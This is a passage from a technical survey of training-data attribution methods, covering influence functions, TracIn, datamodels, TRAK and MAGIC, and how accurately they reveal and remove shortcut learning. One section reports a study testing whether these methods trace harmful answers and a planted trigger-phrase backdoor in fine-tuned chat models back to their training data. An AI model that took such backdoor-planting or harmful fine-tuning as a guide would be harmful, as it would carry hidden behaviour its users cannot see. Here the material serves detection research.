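In Koh and Liang's convention, these are +0.108 and −3.17. Each aligned example slightly harms the prediction on the new conflicting example, and the one conflicting training example greatly helps it. Removing one aligned example changes the loss on the new example by an estimated −0.0108, and refitting the model without the aligned example gives −0.0117. For the conflicting training example, the estimate is +0.317 and refitting gives +0.504. This estimate is less accurate because removing the only evidence against the shortcut is a large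 change.

The scores differ 29-fold for two reasons. The conflicting example's residual, 1 − margin, is 4.6 times as large because the model fits that example badly. The remaining factor of 6.5 comes from the direction of its input. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the resistance of the other training points. Nine examples constrain the model's output at (1, 2), but only one has the input (1, −2), so changing that example's weight changes the model more.

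The effect of removing an example depends on how the weight penalty is treated. The refit above leaves each of the nine remaining examples at weight 1/10 and the penalty unchanged. Rerunning the training code without the example would average over nine examples, which gives the data more weight relative to the penalty, and the probe's loss would fall by 0.0349 instead of 0.0117. Koh and Liang include the penalty in each example's loss, and with their definition the influence function gives −0.0327 for this case. The two estimates differ by a factor of three because they define "removing an example" differently, and each is correct for its own definition.

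### The cost for a network

With n training examples and p weights, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is infeasible for a network with millions of weights. Koh and Liang avoid forming the Hessian by approximating s = H⁻¹∇ℓ(probe) with Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They compute s once per probe, then score each training example using the dot product of its gradient with s.

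Koh and Liang approximate s in two ways. The first is conjugate gradients, a standard method for solving linear equations, which goes through the whole training set at every iteration. The second takes less computation and uses the series H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …, which for a single weight with H = 0.5 is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Each term needs one more Hessian product, which they estimate from a single randomly chosen training example. With t terms and r repeats to reduce noise, the total computation is on the order of np + rtp, and they found that rt could be about as small as n.

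Neural networks also violate the assumptions behind influence functions. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and the Hessian H can have directions of negative curvature, in which case the quadratic approximation to the loss has no minimum. The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant λ to the diagonal of H. This amounts to assuming a weight penalty that training never used. Koh and Liang set λ to 0.01 for a small convolutional network.

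Many implementations also restrict the calculation to the last layer. This treats the features computed by earlier layers as fixed, so the score omits each example's effect on them.

### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, measure influence over the whole training run instead of only at its end point. If each step used one example, the fall in the probe's loss at that step could be credited to that example. The idealised score of an example z is the sum of these credits over all the steps that used z. The idealised scores of all the training examples sum to the total fall in the probe's loss over training.

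Since steps are small, the fall at one step is approximately the step size η times the product of two gradients, those of the training example and the probe. Recording this at every step would require knowing the probe before training. TracIn therefore uses k saved copies of the weights, or checkpoints:

TracIn(z, probe) = Σ over checkpoints i of ηᵢ ∇ℓ(z, θᵢ) · ∇ℓ(probe, θᵢ)

For example, suppose the ten-example model starts training at zero weights with a step size of 0.1 and uses all ten examples in its first step. Each example's score is then its gradient product multiplied by the step size and divided by ten. The gradient product is −3 for each aligned example and 5 for the conflicting one, so their scores are −0.03 and +0.05. The ten scores sum to −0.22, which predicts that the probe's loss will rise by 0.22. It actually rises by 0.24. The aligned examples therefore do much of their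 harm at the start of training, when the model has fitted nothing and they outnumber the conflicting example nine to one.

The method needs one gradient per training example per checkpoint and no Hessian. Garima and colleagues found that weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, so one can ignore the step sizes. However, the checkpoint formula assumes that training visited each example exactly once between checkpoints. The idealised version assumes plain gradient descent on one example per step, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that using gradients from only a few checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. The definition itself also counts only the immediate change in the probe's loss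 when the model trains on an example, and leaves out how that step altered the rest of the run.

TracIn and influence functions also measure different things. At an unpenalised minimum the training gradients cancel, so influence scores sum to zero over the training set, whereas TracIn scores sum approximately to the total fall in loss. Garima and colleagues give the example of a training set that contains two copies of a picture. Deleting one copy has almost no effect, so an influence function correctly gives both a low score, even if the pair matters a lot. TracIn credits each copy for the steps that used it. This difference matters for shortcuts because thousands of pictures of gulls over water have nearly the same background.

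### Outliers and gradient cosine

An example with a large gradient gets a large score for almost any probe. Such examples are often mislabelled or unusual, and the same few appear as the explanation for very different predictions. Barshan and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 by listing the five most helpful training examples for each of 10,000 test images. The lists produced with influence functions contained only 4,869 different training examples, and the network gave the labels of these examples a mean probability of 0.511.

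Their remedy limits how much the explanation may disturb the model as a whole. They look for the example that changes the probe's loss most among all changes in weighting that move the model's weights by the same small distance. This leads to a simple formula, the influence score divided by the size of the shift that the training example causes:

I(z, probe) / ‖H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)‖

Another version of relative influence, for models trained by maximum likelihood, fixes the expected change in the model's losses instead of the distance the weights move. It divides an example's influence score by the square root of the example's influence on itself. The lists ranked by relative influence covered 26,430 training examples with a mean probability of 0.928. Retraining a digit classifier without each probe's top example moved the weights by 0.039 on average when the example was chosen by influence functions,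 and by about a tenth of that when it was chosen by relative influence.

The division is costly, since the denominator needs an inverse-Hessian product for every training example. Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, simplify the idea by dropping the Hessian altogether and using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients at one set of weights:

cos(z, probe) = ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(probe) / (‖∇ℓ(z)‖ ‖∇ℓ(probe)‖)

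The score lies between −1 and 1 and requires computing one gradient per training example. The table compares the scores for the conflicting probe in the ten-example model, all computed with the final weights.

| Score | Each aligned example | Conflicting example |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −0.108 | 3.17 |
| Gradient product | −0.800 | 6.07 |
| Influence divided by weight shift | −1.10 | 2.15 |
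| Gradient cosine | −0.600 | 1 |

All four methods give the same signs, but they differ in how much weight they give the conflicting example. Its score is 29 times the size of an aligned example's with influence functions, 7.6 times with the gradient product, and about twice with either of the normalised scores. With influence functions, the nine aligned examples total −0.97, much smaller in magnitude than the conflicting example's 3.17. With the gradient product, they total −7.2 and outweigh the conflicting example.

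Which of these is better depends on the purpose. Barshan and colleagues wanted examples that would satisfy a user who asks why the model made a prediction, and they acknowledge that high-loss examples may be what someone debugging a model needs. An image that conflicts with a shortcut usually has a high loss, so the "outliers" that normalising suppresses include the most useful training examples for work on spurious correlations.

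Normalising helps with aligned examples. As the previous section explained, their gradients shrink once the background has given them a large margin, so by the end of training they contribute little to a gradient product. The cosine ignores gradient size, so these examples can still score highly. But it no longer predicts how much removing an example would change the model, and the sum of cosines over a group of examples has no clear meaning.

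Han and Tsvetkov show that the gradient for the correct label's row of last-layer weights is (p − 1)h, where p is the probability of that label and h is the feature vector that reaches the layer. For two examples with the same label, the factors p − 1 cancel, so the gradient cosine equals the cosine between their feature vectors. It therefore measures how similarly the network represents the two examples, but not how the last layer uses those features. In the ten-example model, the cosine of −0.6 also depends only on the inputs, so it would be the same after training had removed the shortcut, as long as the margins stayed below 1.

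### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, use no gradients. They train a large number of models on random subsets of the training set, record each model's output on the probe, and fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset:

output on the probe ≈ Σ over i in the subset of τᵢ

The coefficient τᵢ is the score of training example i. The output is the correct-class margin, which is the network's raw score for the right label minus its highest raw score for any other. Unlike a simple record of right or wrong, the margin retains information about confidence, and it suits least-squares regression better. The fit includes a lasso penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The penalty reflects an expectation that any one prediction depends on few training examples.

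For CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the training set. Each network took 17 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so training them all would take about 59 days on one processor. The same networks serve for every probe, so the computing time per probe is small when there are thousands of probes. They fitted a separate regression for each of the 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images.

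A datamodel measures the average effect of including an example when a random half of the rest is missing. This captures the effect of a duplicated example better than deleting it from the full set does, because the other copy is absent half of the time. But the scores describe models trained on half the data. A random half of Waterbirds contains about 28 waterbirds on land instead of 56, and a network trained on so few exceptions may rely on the background more than one trained on the full set. The linear form also leaves out interactions, such as an image that matters only if another is missing.

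Ilyas and colleagues stress that a datamodel describes all the networks a training procedure might produce, including the variation between random seeds. An influence function or TracIn score describes one particular network. The average over networks is the relevant quantity for choosing better training data, but repairing a network that is already in use requires scores for that network.

### TRAK

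Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, aim for scores like those of datamodels from far fewer trained models. They treat the network as if it were a logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had a good estimate of the effect of leaving out an example. The output they explain is f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label. The method has five steps:

1. Replace the network by its linear approximation around the trained weights. The model is now a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients ∇f(zᵢ).
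2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix that shortens it from p numbers, one per weight, to a much smaller number k. A result by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that this approximately preserves the products between gradients, up to a common factor. Call the shortened gradient φᵢ.
3. Estimate the effect of each training example with one Newton step, the same type of calculation as in the influence function.
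4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a different random subset, and average.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

For a single model, step 3 gives

τᵢ = φ(probe)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

where Φ is the matrix with the shortened training gradients as rows, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example i. The last factor is close to zero for an example that the model already fits well. The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian. Park and colleagues point out that one can reach the same formula from the influence function through a standard approximation of the Hessian that rules out negative curvature. They sum over training examples instead of averaging, so the score already contains the factor 1/n. A positive score means that the example raises the probe's output.

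Step 2 makes the calculation feasible. For a network with 25 million weights, the gradients of all Waterbirds training images contain about 120 billion numbers. Step 2 with k = 1,000 would reduce this to under 5 million, and ΦᵀΦ would be a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

Park and colleagues drop two parts of the classical formula. One weights each example by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the curvature of its loss. The other is a denominator that corrects for examples that strongly influence their own predictions. The ten-example model has an analogous denominator, equal to 0.91 for an aligned example and 0.74 for the conflicting one. Including it makes the estimated change in the probe's margin exact for both. Without it, the estimated effect of removing the conflicting example is a quarter too small. Park and colleagues report that neither part had much effect on their estimates, though one would expect the denominator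 to matter most for rare examples.

Two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds can disagree about an image. No training example can account for that difference, so it adds noise to the scores, which the averaging reduces. Training each model on a different subset also helps with duplicates and other redundancy. The method requires training these models and, for each one, computing a gradient for every training example and every probe. Park and colleagues say that TRAK can match datamodels while being 100 to 1,000 times faster to compute.

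Jain and colleagues, who use TRAK to choose training data, average over 100 trials. The last factor in their printed formula uses the probe's probability instead of the training example's. This looks like a misprint, because it would make the factor the same for every training example, so Park and colleagues' formula is the one to implement.

### From a prediction to a measure of bias

Nothing in the derivation of the influence function requires the quantity of interest to be a loss. The inverse Hessian and the training gradient describe how the weights move, and the probe enters only in the last step. Chen and colleagues replace the probe's loss there by a bias measure B that one can differentiate with respect to the weights. With the sign used above:

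I_B(z) = ∇B(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

A positive score means z reduces the bias, and removing z changes B by about I_B/n. The calculation needs one inverse-Hessian product for the bias measure, however many examples the measure uses, and then one dot product per training example. Ranking the training set by its contribution to a bias therefore takes about as much computation as explaining a single prediction.

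For counterfactual bias, ∇B is the gradient of the output on the first member of each pair minus the gradient on the second, averaged over all pairs. Because the definition takes the absolute value of the difference in outputs, a pair's term changes sign when that difference is negative. Chen and colleagues omit this sign change, which makes no difference if the first member of each pair always has the higher output. They also omit a minus sign from the counterfactual version of their general formula, and a factor of 1/n from the change in weights after a removal, although they average the Hessian. In the ten-example model, omitting that factor would make the change ten times too large.

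The spurious input in that model changes from 2 to −2 within a counterfactual pair, so the margin changes by 4 × 0.215 = 0.860. If B is this change, its gradient is (0, 4), and the scores are −0.312 for an aligned example and +3.32 for the conflicting one. The estimated fall in B from removing an aligned example is 0.031, and the actual fall after refitting is 0.034.

Koh and Liang also derive the effect of altering an example, by shifting weight from the old version to the new one. If one aligned example were changed to its counterfactual, (1, −2), the estimated fall in B would be (3.32 + 0.31)/10 = 0.363. The actual fall after refitting is 0.299, nearly nine times the effect of deleting the example. Changing an image's background has more effect than discarding the image because it removes evidence for the shortcut and also adds evidence against it.

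These scores can also distinguish between aligned examples. Suppose one of the nine has a core input of 2, like a photograph in which the bird is unusually clear. After refitting, the scores for B are:

| Training example | Inputs | Score for the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, ordinary (eight of them) | (1, 2) | −0.368 |
| Aligned, clear core input | (2, 2) | +0.022 |
| Conflicting | (1, −2) | +3.39 |

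The clear example contributes almost nothing to the bias, although its background points to the right label. (Its score is slightly positive because its margin is above 1, which squared loss penalises.) All nine aligned examples have the same group label, so the label couldn't show this difference.

Chen and colleagues checked their scores on a logistic regression that tells the digits 3 and 8 apart, trained on images in which colour matched the digit 95% of the time. The training examples that most reduced the bias were among the 5% whose colour conflicted with the digit, while those that most increased it had matching colours. The ten-example model showed the same pattern. This test used real digits, but the objective was still convex.

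The formula works for any differentiable measure, and what counts as harm depends on the measure chosen. Chen and colleagues also write it out for demographic parity, which compares the average output between the two values of the spurious attribute. On data with the Waterbirds training mix, a perfect classifier would label 85% of the images with water backgrounds as waterbirds, but only 2% of those with land backgrounds. Its parity gap would be over 80 percentage points even if it didn't use the background, and training examples that helped it recognise birds would receive bad scores. Demographic parity is therefore a sensible target here only on a test set with balanced groups. Equal opportunity, which they also cover, compares average outputs only among examples of one class, so a perfect classifier has no gap on any mix.

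Worst-group accuracy needs a substitute, since accuracy changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Jain and colleagues use the margin instead. Because TRAK scores are additive, the score of a training example for a whole group is the average of its scores for the group's validation examples. They then combine the groups, giving more weight to those with a higher loss:

Aᵢ = Σ over groups g of exp(βℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ over groups g of exp(βℓ_g)

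Here ℓ_g is the model's average loss on group g, and τ(g)ᵢ is the group score of training example i. At β = 0 all groups count equally, and a very large β gives nearly all the weight to the group with the highest loss. Jain and colleagues set β to 1 without tuning it. For example, if the group losses were 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2, the group with a loss of 1.2 would get 48% of the weight.

The method needs group labels only for the validation examples, and it needs no counterfactual pairs. It is less specific than a score for counterfactual bias. A low Aᵢ means that an example harms the groups on which the model does badly, but the cause could be a mislabelled waterbird or a surplus of landbirds rather than the background.

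## How accurate are influence scores?

In the ten-example model, the influence function was close for one aligned example and well short for the conflicting one. Removing eight aligned examples gives a larger relative error than either:

| Examples removed | Predicted change in the probe's loss | Change after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| One aligned | −0.011 | −0.012 |
| Eight aligned | −0.086 | −0.260 |
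| The conflicting one | +0.317 | +0.504 |

The estimate uses the curvature of the loss with all ten examples and adds up the effects of removing examples individually. But the aligned examples contribute to that curvature, so each removal reduces it and the next removal moves the weights further. Along the spurious weight, the curvature falls from 5 with all ten examples to 1.8 when only one aligned and one conflicting example remain. The first removal lowers the probe's loss by 0.012 and the eighth by 0.078, but the estimate is 0.011 for each.

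Removing the conflicting example also changes the curvature, which explains about three-fifths of the shortfall in the last row. The rest arises because the probe's loss rises faster the further the margin falls, while a first-order estimate extends it as a straight line.

Removing a spurious correlation by deleting training examples can require very large deletions. Equalising the number of aligned and conflicting images within each class of Waterbirds would mean discarding 4,315 of the 4,795 training images. The deleted examples are also coherent, meaning that they resemble one another. Deleting a coherent group removes most of what constrained the model in one direction, rather than weakening its constraints roughly evenly as deleting a few random examples would.

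### Groups of examples in convex models

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested influence estimates for removing coherent groups of training examples. They used logistic regression, whose objective is convex, so refitting gives a clear answer. For each of five datasets, with 1,800 to 55,000 training examples, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the data. Most groups consisted of examples that shared a feature value, clustered together, or had strong influence on the same test example. They then refitted the model without each group.

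The estimates ranked the groups well. Their Spearman correlation with the actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means two orderings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The estimated effect sizes were often far off, usually too small. But for groups whose removal lowers the test loss, the estimates did not err consistently in one direction, so someone deleting harmful examples can't treat the estimate as a lower bound on the benefit.

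Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the correlation does not hold, so the good rankings depend on properties of real datasets that their theory does not fully explain. Recomputing the Hessian without the group and taking one Newton step is more accurate. With squared loss, this gives the refitted weights exactly and would reproduce the last column of the table above. But it needs a new Hessian for every group, so it loses much of the computational advantage over refitting.

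### Single examples in neural networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence scores with retraining in networks of increasing depth. For a test example with a high loss, they removed each of the 40 highest-scoring training examples in turn and continued training from the existing weights for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the Spearman correlations for networks trained with a weight penalty. MNIST here is the original set of handwritten digits, without colours.

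| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet (44,000 weights) | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Each figure comes from one test example and 40 training examples, so the sampling error is around 0.16, but the decline with depth is too consistent to be due to chance. In a small network on the Iris flower dataset, where the researchers could compute the Hessian exactly, the correlation was 0.97 with a weight penalty and 0.51 without one. On CIFAR-10, however, VGG13 and ResNet18 gave better estimates without the penalty. Basu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to sharper curvature in deep networks, while Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, consider the reason unclear.

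Accuracy also depends on which test and training examples are used. For the small digit network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test examples. It fell considerably when the training examples came from the 30th percentile of scores instead of the top, which suggests that the top of a ranking is more reliable than its middle.

Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they tried on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. These correlations are weak evidence about influence functions because the reference was unreliable. When the researchers trained the original model for two more passes without removing any images, its loss on one of the test images changed by 0.679, which is large enough to hide the effect of deleting a single training image.

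### The question that the estimate answers

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that most of the mismatch comes from comparing the estimate with the wrong thing. They split the difference between an influence estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

- **Warm start.** Retraining from random weights can reach a different minimum from retraining that begins at the trained weights.
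- **Proximity.** Damping keeps the new weights near the old ones, while retraining leaves them free to move.
- **Non-convergence.** If training stopped early, further training changes the model even when nothing is missing from the data.
- **Linearisation.** The estimate replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- **Solver error.** Practical methods only approximate the inverse-Hessian product.

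In their networks the first three parts dominated. They therefore defined a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which leaves out those three. For a removed example z it is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θ̂, xᵢ)) − (1/n) ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²

Here f is the network's output, θ̂ is the trained weights and λ is the damping. D measures how far the new output on a training example is from the old one. With cross-entropy, the first term amounts to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the labels. The PBRF thus describes the effect of removing one training example while keeping the model's other predictions and its weights close to what they were.

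The table gives the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and three reference values on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These correlations come from about 20 removals per network, so each entry is a rough estimate, but the contrast between the columns is large. Bae and colleagues removed random training examples, whose effects are small and hard to rank. This may be why their correlations with retraining are lower than those of Basu and colleagues, who removed the highest-scoring examples. The two groups also disagree about the warm start. Basu and colleagues found that retraining from the trained weights gave similar correlations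 to retraining from scratch, so they treated it as an adequate substitute.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) as its target for language models, but the PBRF is only partly relevant to deconfounding. Because it keeps the outputs on the training set near those of the biased model, it describes a small departure from that model rather than what the network would have learned without the removed images. Bae and colleagues also found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more examples, so a good match for single examples doesn't carry over to large groups.

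### Why predictions fade during training

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) attribute the inaccuracy of influence scores mainly to the path that training takes. They proved that if the Hessian at a stationary point is invertible, a slightly reweighted loss has a stationary point nearby, which the influence function correctly approximates. The lack of convexity is therefore less damaging than it seems, but retraining is not guaranteed to end at that nearby point.

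A model with one parameter shows why. Suppose two training runs differ slightly after the first step because one gave an example less weight. With step size η and curvature h, each further step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. The difference shrinks if h is positive, as in the ten-example model, and grows if h is negative. Schioppa and colleagues measured a curvature of about −5 in one direction of their image network. At a step size of 0.01, a constant curvature of −5 would enlarge the difference by 5% per step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps.

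Their general result is that the distance between the weights of the two runs has an upper bound that grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes. When they gave 16 training examples extra weight, the actual distance also grew exponentially in both BERT (a language network) and a ResNet. A first-order estimate can't be accurate once the distance is no longer proportional to the change in the data.

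To measure the consequences, they reduced the weight of a single training example and continued training with the same order of batches, repeating this for 32 examples. They then compared the resulting losses on 16 test examples with the influence scores. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then dropped to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily.

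Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores are better suited to predicting the effects of a short period of fine-tuning. They took the 50 examples that most supported a wrong prediction, changed their labels to the correct label for the test example, and trained on them for up to 50 steps. With BERT, this corrected mistakes much more reliably than doing the same with random examples that had the wrongly predicted label. With the ResNet, the success rate was only 2% higher on average than with random examples, and corrections took 6% fewer steps.

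The experiment shows that the scores can identify examples whose gradients will move a prediction, but not that those examples caused the mistake. Most of the original labels were correct, so the correction trained the model on false labels.

### Language models

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three gradient-based methods ranked the expected training examples first. The expected examples were harmful ones for a harmful answer, ones of the same class for a classification, and ones with the same trigger phrase for a planted backdoor. The tests used two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion weights. Both were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. The baseline was representation similarity, which compares the network's internal features for two texts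 without using gradients.

The table gives the accuracy of identifying the most influential example for Llama 2.

| Task | Best gradient-based method | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotion of a sentence | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Arithmetic problems | 99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor with five triggers | 42.6% | 100% |

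The baseline, representation similarity, is less accurate further down the list. In the setting with 8% harmful data, Li and colleagues checked how many of the 20 harmful examples ranked in the top 20. Representation similarity found 51% of them for Llama 2 but only 16% for Mistral. The gradient-based methods found 10% to 14%, compared with 8% for a random list.

This is a test of retrieval. Li and colleagues decided in advance which examples should be influential, and these were always the ones most similar to the probe, which favours a similarity measure. Their additional check, in which they fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected, is more informative. The similarity baseline's selections made better training sets on two of the three classification datasets. They did not test gradient cosine.

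They offer several explanations for the failures. One is that damping can overwhelm the Hessian, which makes its inverse nearly a multiple of the identity and reduces the method to a gradient product. This holds in directions where the curvature is small compared with the damping. They also point out that fine-tuning moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, on harmful and benign data, although the success rate of harmful prompts rose by 91 percentage points with the harmful data and 0.24 with the benign data. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because their scores also depend on the direction in which the weights move.

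*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with three applications: selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing a stated fact to its source. No method was best on all three, and in some applications simple baselines, such as a language model used as a classifier, matched or beat attribution.

Of the tasks Jiao and colleagues use to evaluate attribution methods, filtering is the most relevant to shortcuts. The methods must find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. They did substantially worse in a version where the harmless data included examples that look like the unsafe ones but contain a safe response, such as a refusal. An image that conflicts with a shortcut poses a similar difficulty, since it can look much like an aligned image but push the model the other way. The evaluation measures how useful the methods are, not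 how well they agree with retraining, which would require hundreds of training runs.

### Differentiating through the training run

A newer approach computes the effect of each example on the actual training run, including how an early change alters later steps. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so that the final model depends only on how much weight each training example gets. They then calculate the exact derivative of an output with respect to those example weights. For plain gradient descent, the calculation works backwards from the last step T:

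1. Compute the gradient of the output at the final weights, v_T.
2. At each earlier step t, add −η ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₜ) · vₜ₊₁ to the total for every example i in that step's batch.
3. Set vₜ = (I − ηHₜ) vₜ₊₁, where Hₜ is the Hessian of that batch's loss, and go back another step.

TracIn uses a similar product of gradients but has no equivalent of step 3. The calculation uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that recovers the intermediate states of training without storing them all.

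Ilyas and Engstrom used the linear datamodeling score to compare the accuracy of MAGIC with that of TRAK and EK-FAC, an influence function with a more refined approximation of the Hessian. They dropped random subsets of the training data, retrained without each one, and took the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses. With 1% of the data dropped, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image network on CIFAR-10, while the existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other methods did no better than guessing.

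The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it needs a separate pass for every output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a method for recovering the derivatives for many outputs at once. The need for separate passes may not matter much for deconfounding, because a bias measure counts as a single output.

Three other limits matter more. These tests removed data at random, and accuracy fell as the share removed rose towards 20%. An exact derivative doesn't prevent that decline, since the derivative in the ten-example model is exact too. MAGIC also describes only one trained network, as an influence function does.

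Accuracy also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the example weights must not change the derivative wildly. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports a case where this failed, in a model with 86 million parameters. The derivatives over a full training run grew too large to represent, and the score was only 0.17 to 0.22 after the researchers clipped them. The score was 0.86 to 0.99 over windows of 100 steps in a model with 152 million parameters. This fits the finding of Schioppa and colleagues that influence is predictable over short stretches of training.

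### What accuracy does each use need?

Influence scores need the least accuracy when they are used to rank examples for a person to inspect. The most responsible examples must appear near the top, but an error that shrinks every score by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. The evidence supports this use well for convex models. For deep networks, the ordinary influence function agrees too poorly with retraining to trust its exact ranking, so the list needs other checks, such as whether the top examples share a suspicious feature and whether a similarity search finds the same ones.

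Choosing a set to delete also requires knowing how many examples to remove. The ten-example model classifies the probe correctly when refitted without six of the aligned examples, but according to the estimate, removing all nine would not be enough. Retraining after deletions of several sizes and comparing worst-group accuracy can expose such an error, though a poor estimate still wastes computing time.

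A weight update has no such safeguard, because the estimated shift goes directly into the model. When eight aligned examples are removed, the update lowers the spurious weight from 0.215 to 0.153, while refitting brings it to zero. An update is still useful if it reduces the bias without losing accuracy, even if it doesn't reproduce retraining, and one can measure both immediately. Small updates, with the gradients and the Hessian recomputed after each, keep the model in the range where Bae and colleagues and Schioppa and colleagues found the estimates most reliable.

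## Can influence scores reveal that a model uses a shortcut?

Influence scores are more useful for testing whether a model uses a suspected shortcut than for discovering an unknown one. Someone who suspects that a bird classifier relies on the background can compare the scores of training images that show water behind the bird with the scores of those that show land. Without a suspected shortcut, they have only a ranked list of images and must notice what the top ones have in common. Even a positive test result can be weaker evidence than it seems.

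### The confound influence difference

Han and Tsvetkov reduce the test of a named attribute to one number. They choose a probe and take all the training examples with the same label. From the average influence of those that share the probe's spurious attribute, they subtract the average influence of those that don't:

CID(probe) = mean of I(z, probe) over z with the same label and the same spurious attribute − mean of I(z, probe) over z with the same label and a different spurious attribute

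If the probe is a waterbird on land, the confound influence difference (CID) compares the influence of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land with that of the 1,057 images of waterbirds on water. If the model does not use the background, both groups should help the prediction about equally, and the CID should be close to zero.

They illustrate this with a synthetic task in which BERT has to tell short sentences from long ones. The 1,500 training sentences have an average length of 15 in one class and 25 in the other. Each begins with an added word, "Negative" or "Positive", which matches the class 90% of the time. The CID, computed with gradient cosines, was 0.15 for a typical long sentence that began with "Positive". The average over 40 probes was 0.093, compared with an average of 0.019 for a control model trained without the added words.

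The model used the added word. Its accuracy was 76.0% on test sentences where the word matched the class only half the time, compared with 85.0% for a model trained without the word. But relying on it was sensible given the training data. Lengths in each class have a standard deviation of 4, so the best rule based on length alone would be right about 89% of the time, no more often than the added word.

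The control also leaves a gap. A network that has never seen the added words has had no chance to learn them from this data, so its low CID says little about a network that recognises such a word and ignores it. Gradient cosines can fail to separate that network from one that relies on the word. The ten-example model shows this for a conflicting probe:

| Penalty strength | Spurious weight | CID from gradient cosines | CID from influence functions |
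|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.082 | 1.6 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.215 | 1.6 | 3.27 |

With the weaker penalty, the model classifies all ten examples correctly and its spurious weight is less than half as large. However, the cosine version of the CID stays the same, because the cosine in this model depends only on the inputs. The version based on influence functions falls by about two-thirds, but it has no fixed scale. At penalty strength 1, it is 3.27 for a conflicting probe and 0.16 for an aligned one.

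The problem should be milder in a deep network when the gradients are taken with respect to all the weights, because those gradients also depend on how later layers use a feature. Training a control model with the words assigned at random would show how much milder it is. Without this control, a high CID is good evidence that the network represents the attribute, but weaker evidence that its decisions depend on it.

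The CID also requires knowing the spurious attribute of every training example in the comparison. With that knowledge, one could often measure counterfactual bias instead by changing the added word in test sentences. This is more direct and needs no training data. The CID's advantage is that it connects the behaviour to particular training examples, which one can then act on.

### Word overlap in sentence pairs

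Some suspected attributes are a matter of degree, such as how many words two sentences share. In natural language inference, the task behind MultiNLI, a model may answer that the second sentence follows from the first because it reuses the same words. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* tests for this shortcut in a BERT model trained on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs, using 30 pairs from the diagnostic dataset HANS. In HANS, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, but only half of the second sentences follow from the first.

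One probe paired a passive sentence with an active sentence that had the same meaning. The training examples that most supported the model's correct answer included the pair "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price". This pair is unrelated to the probe's subject, but its two phrases share most of their words.

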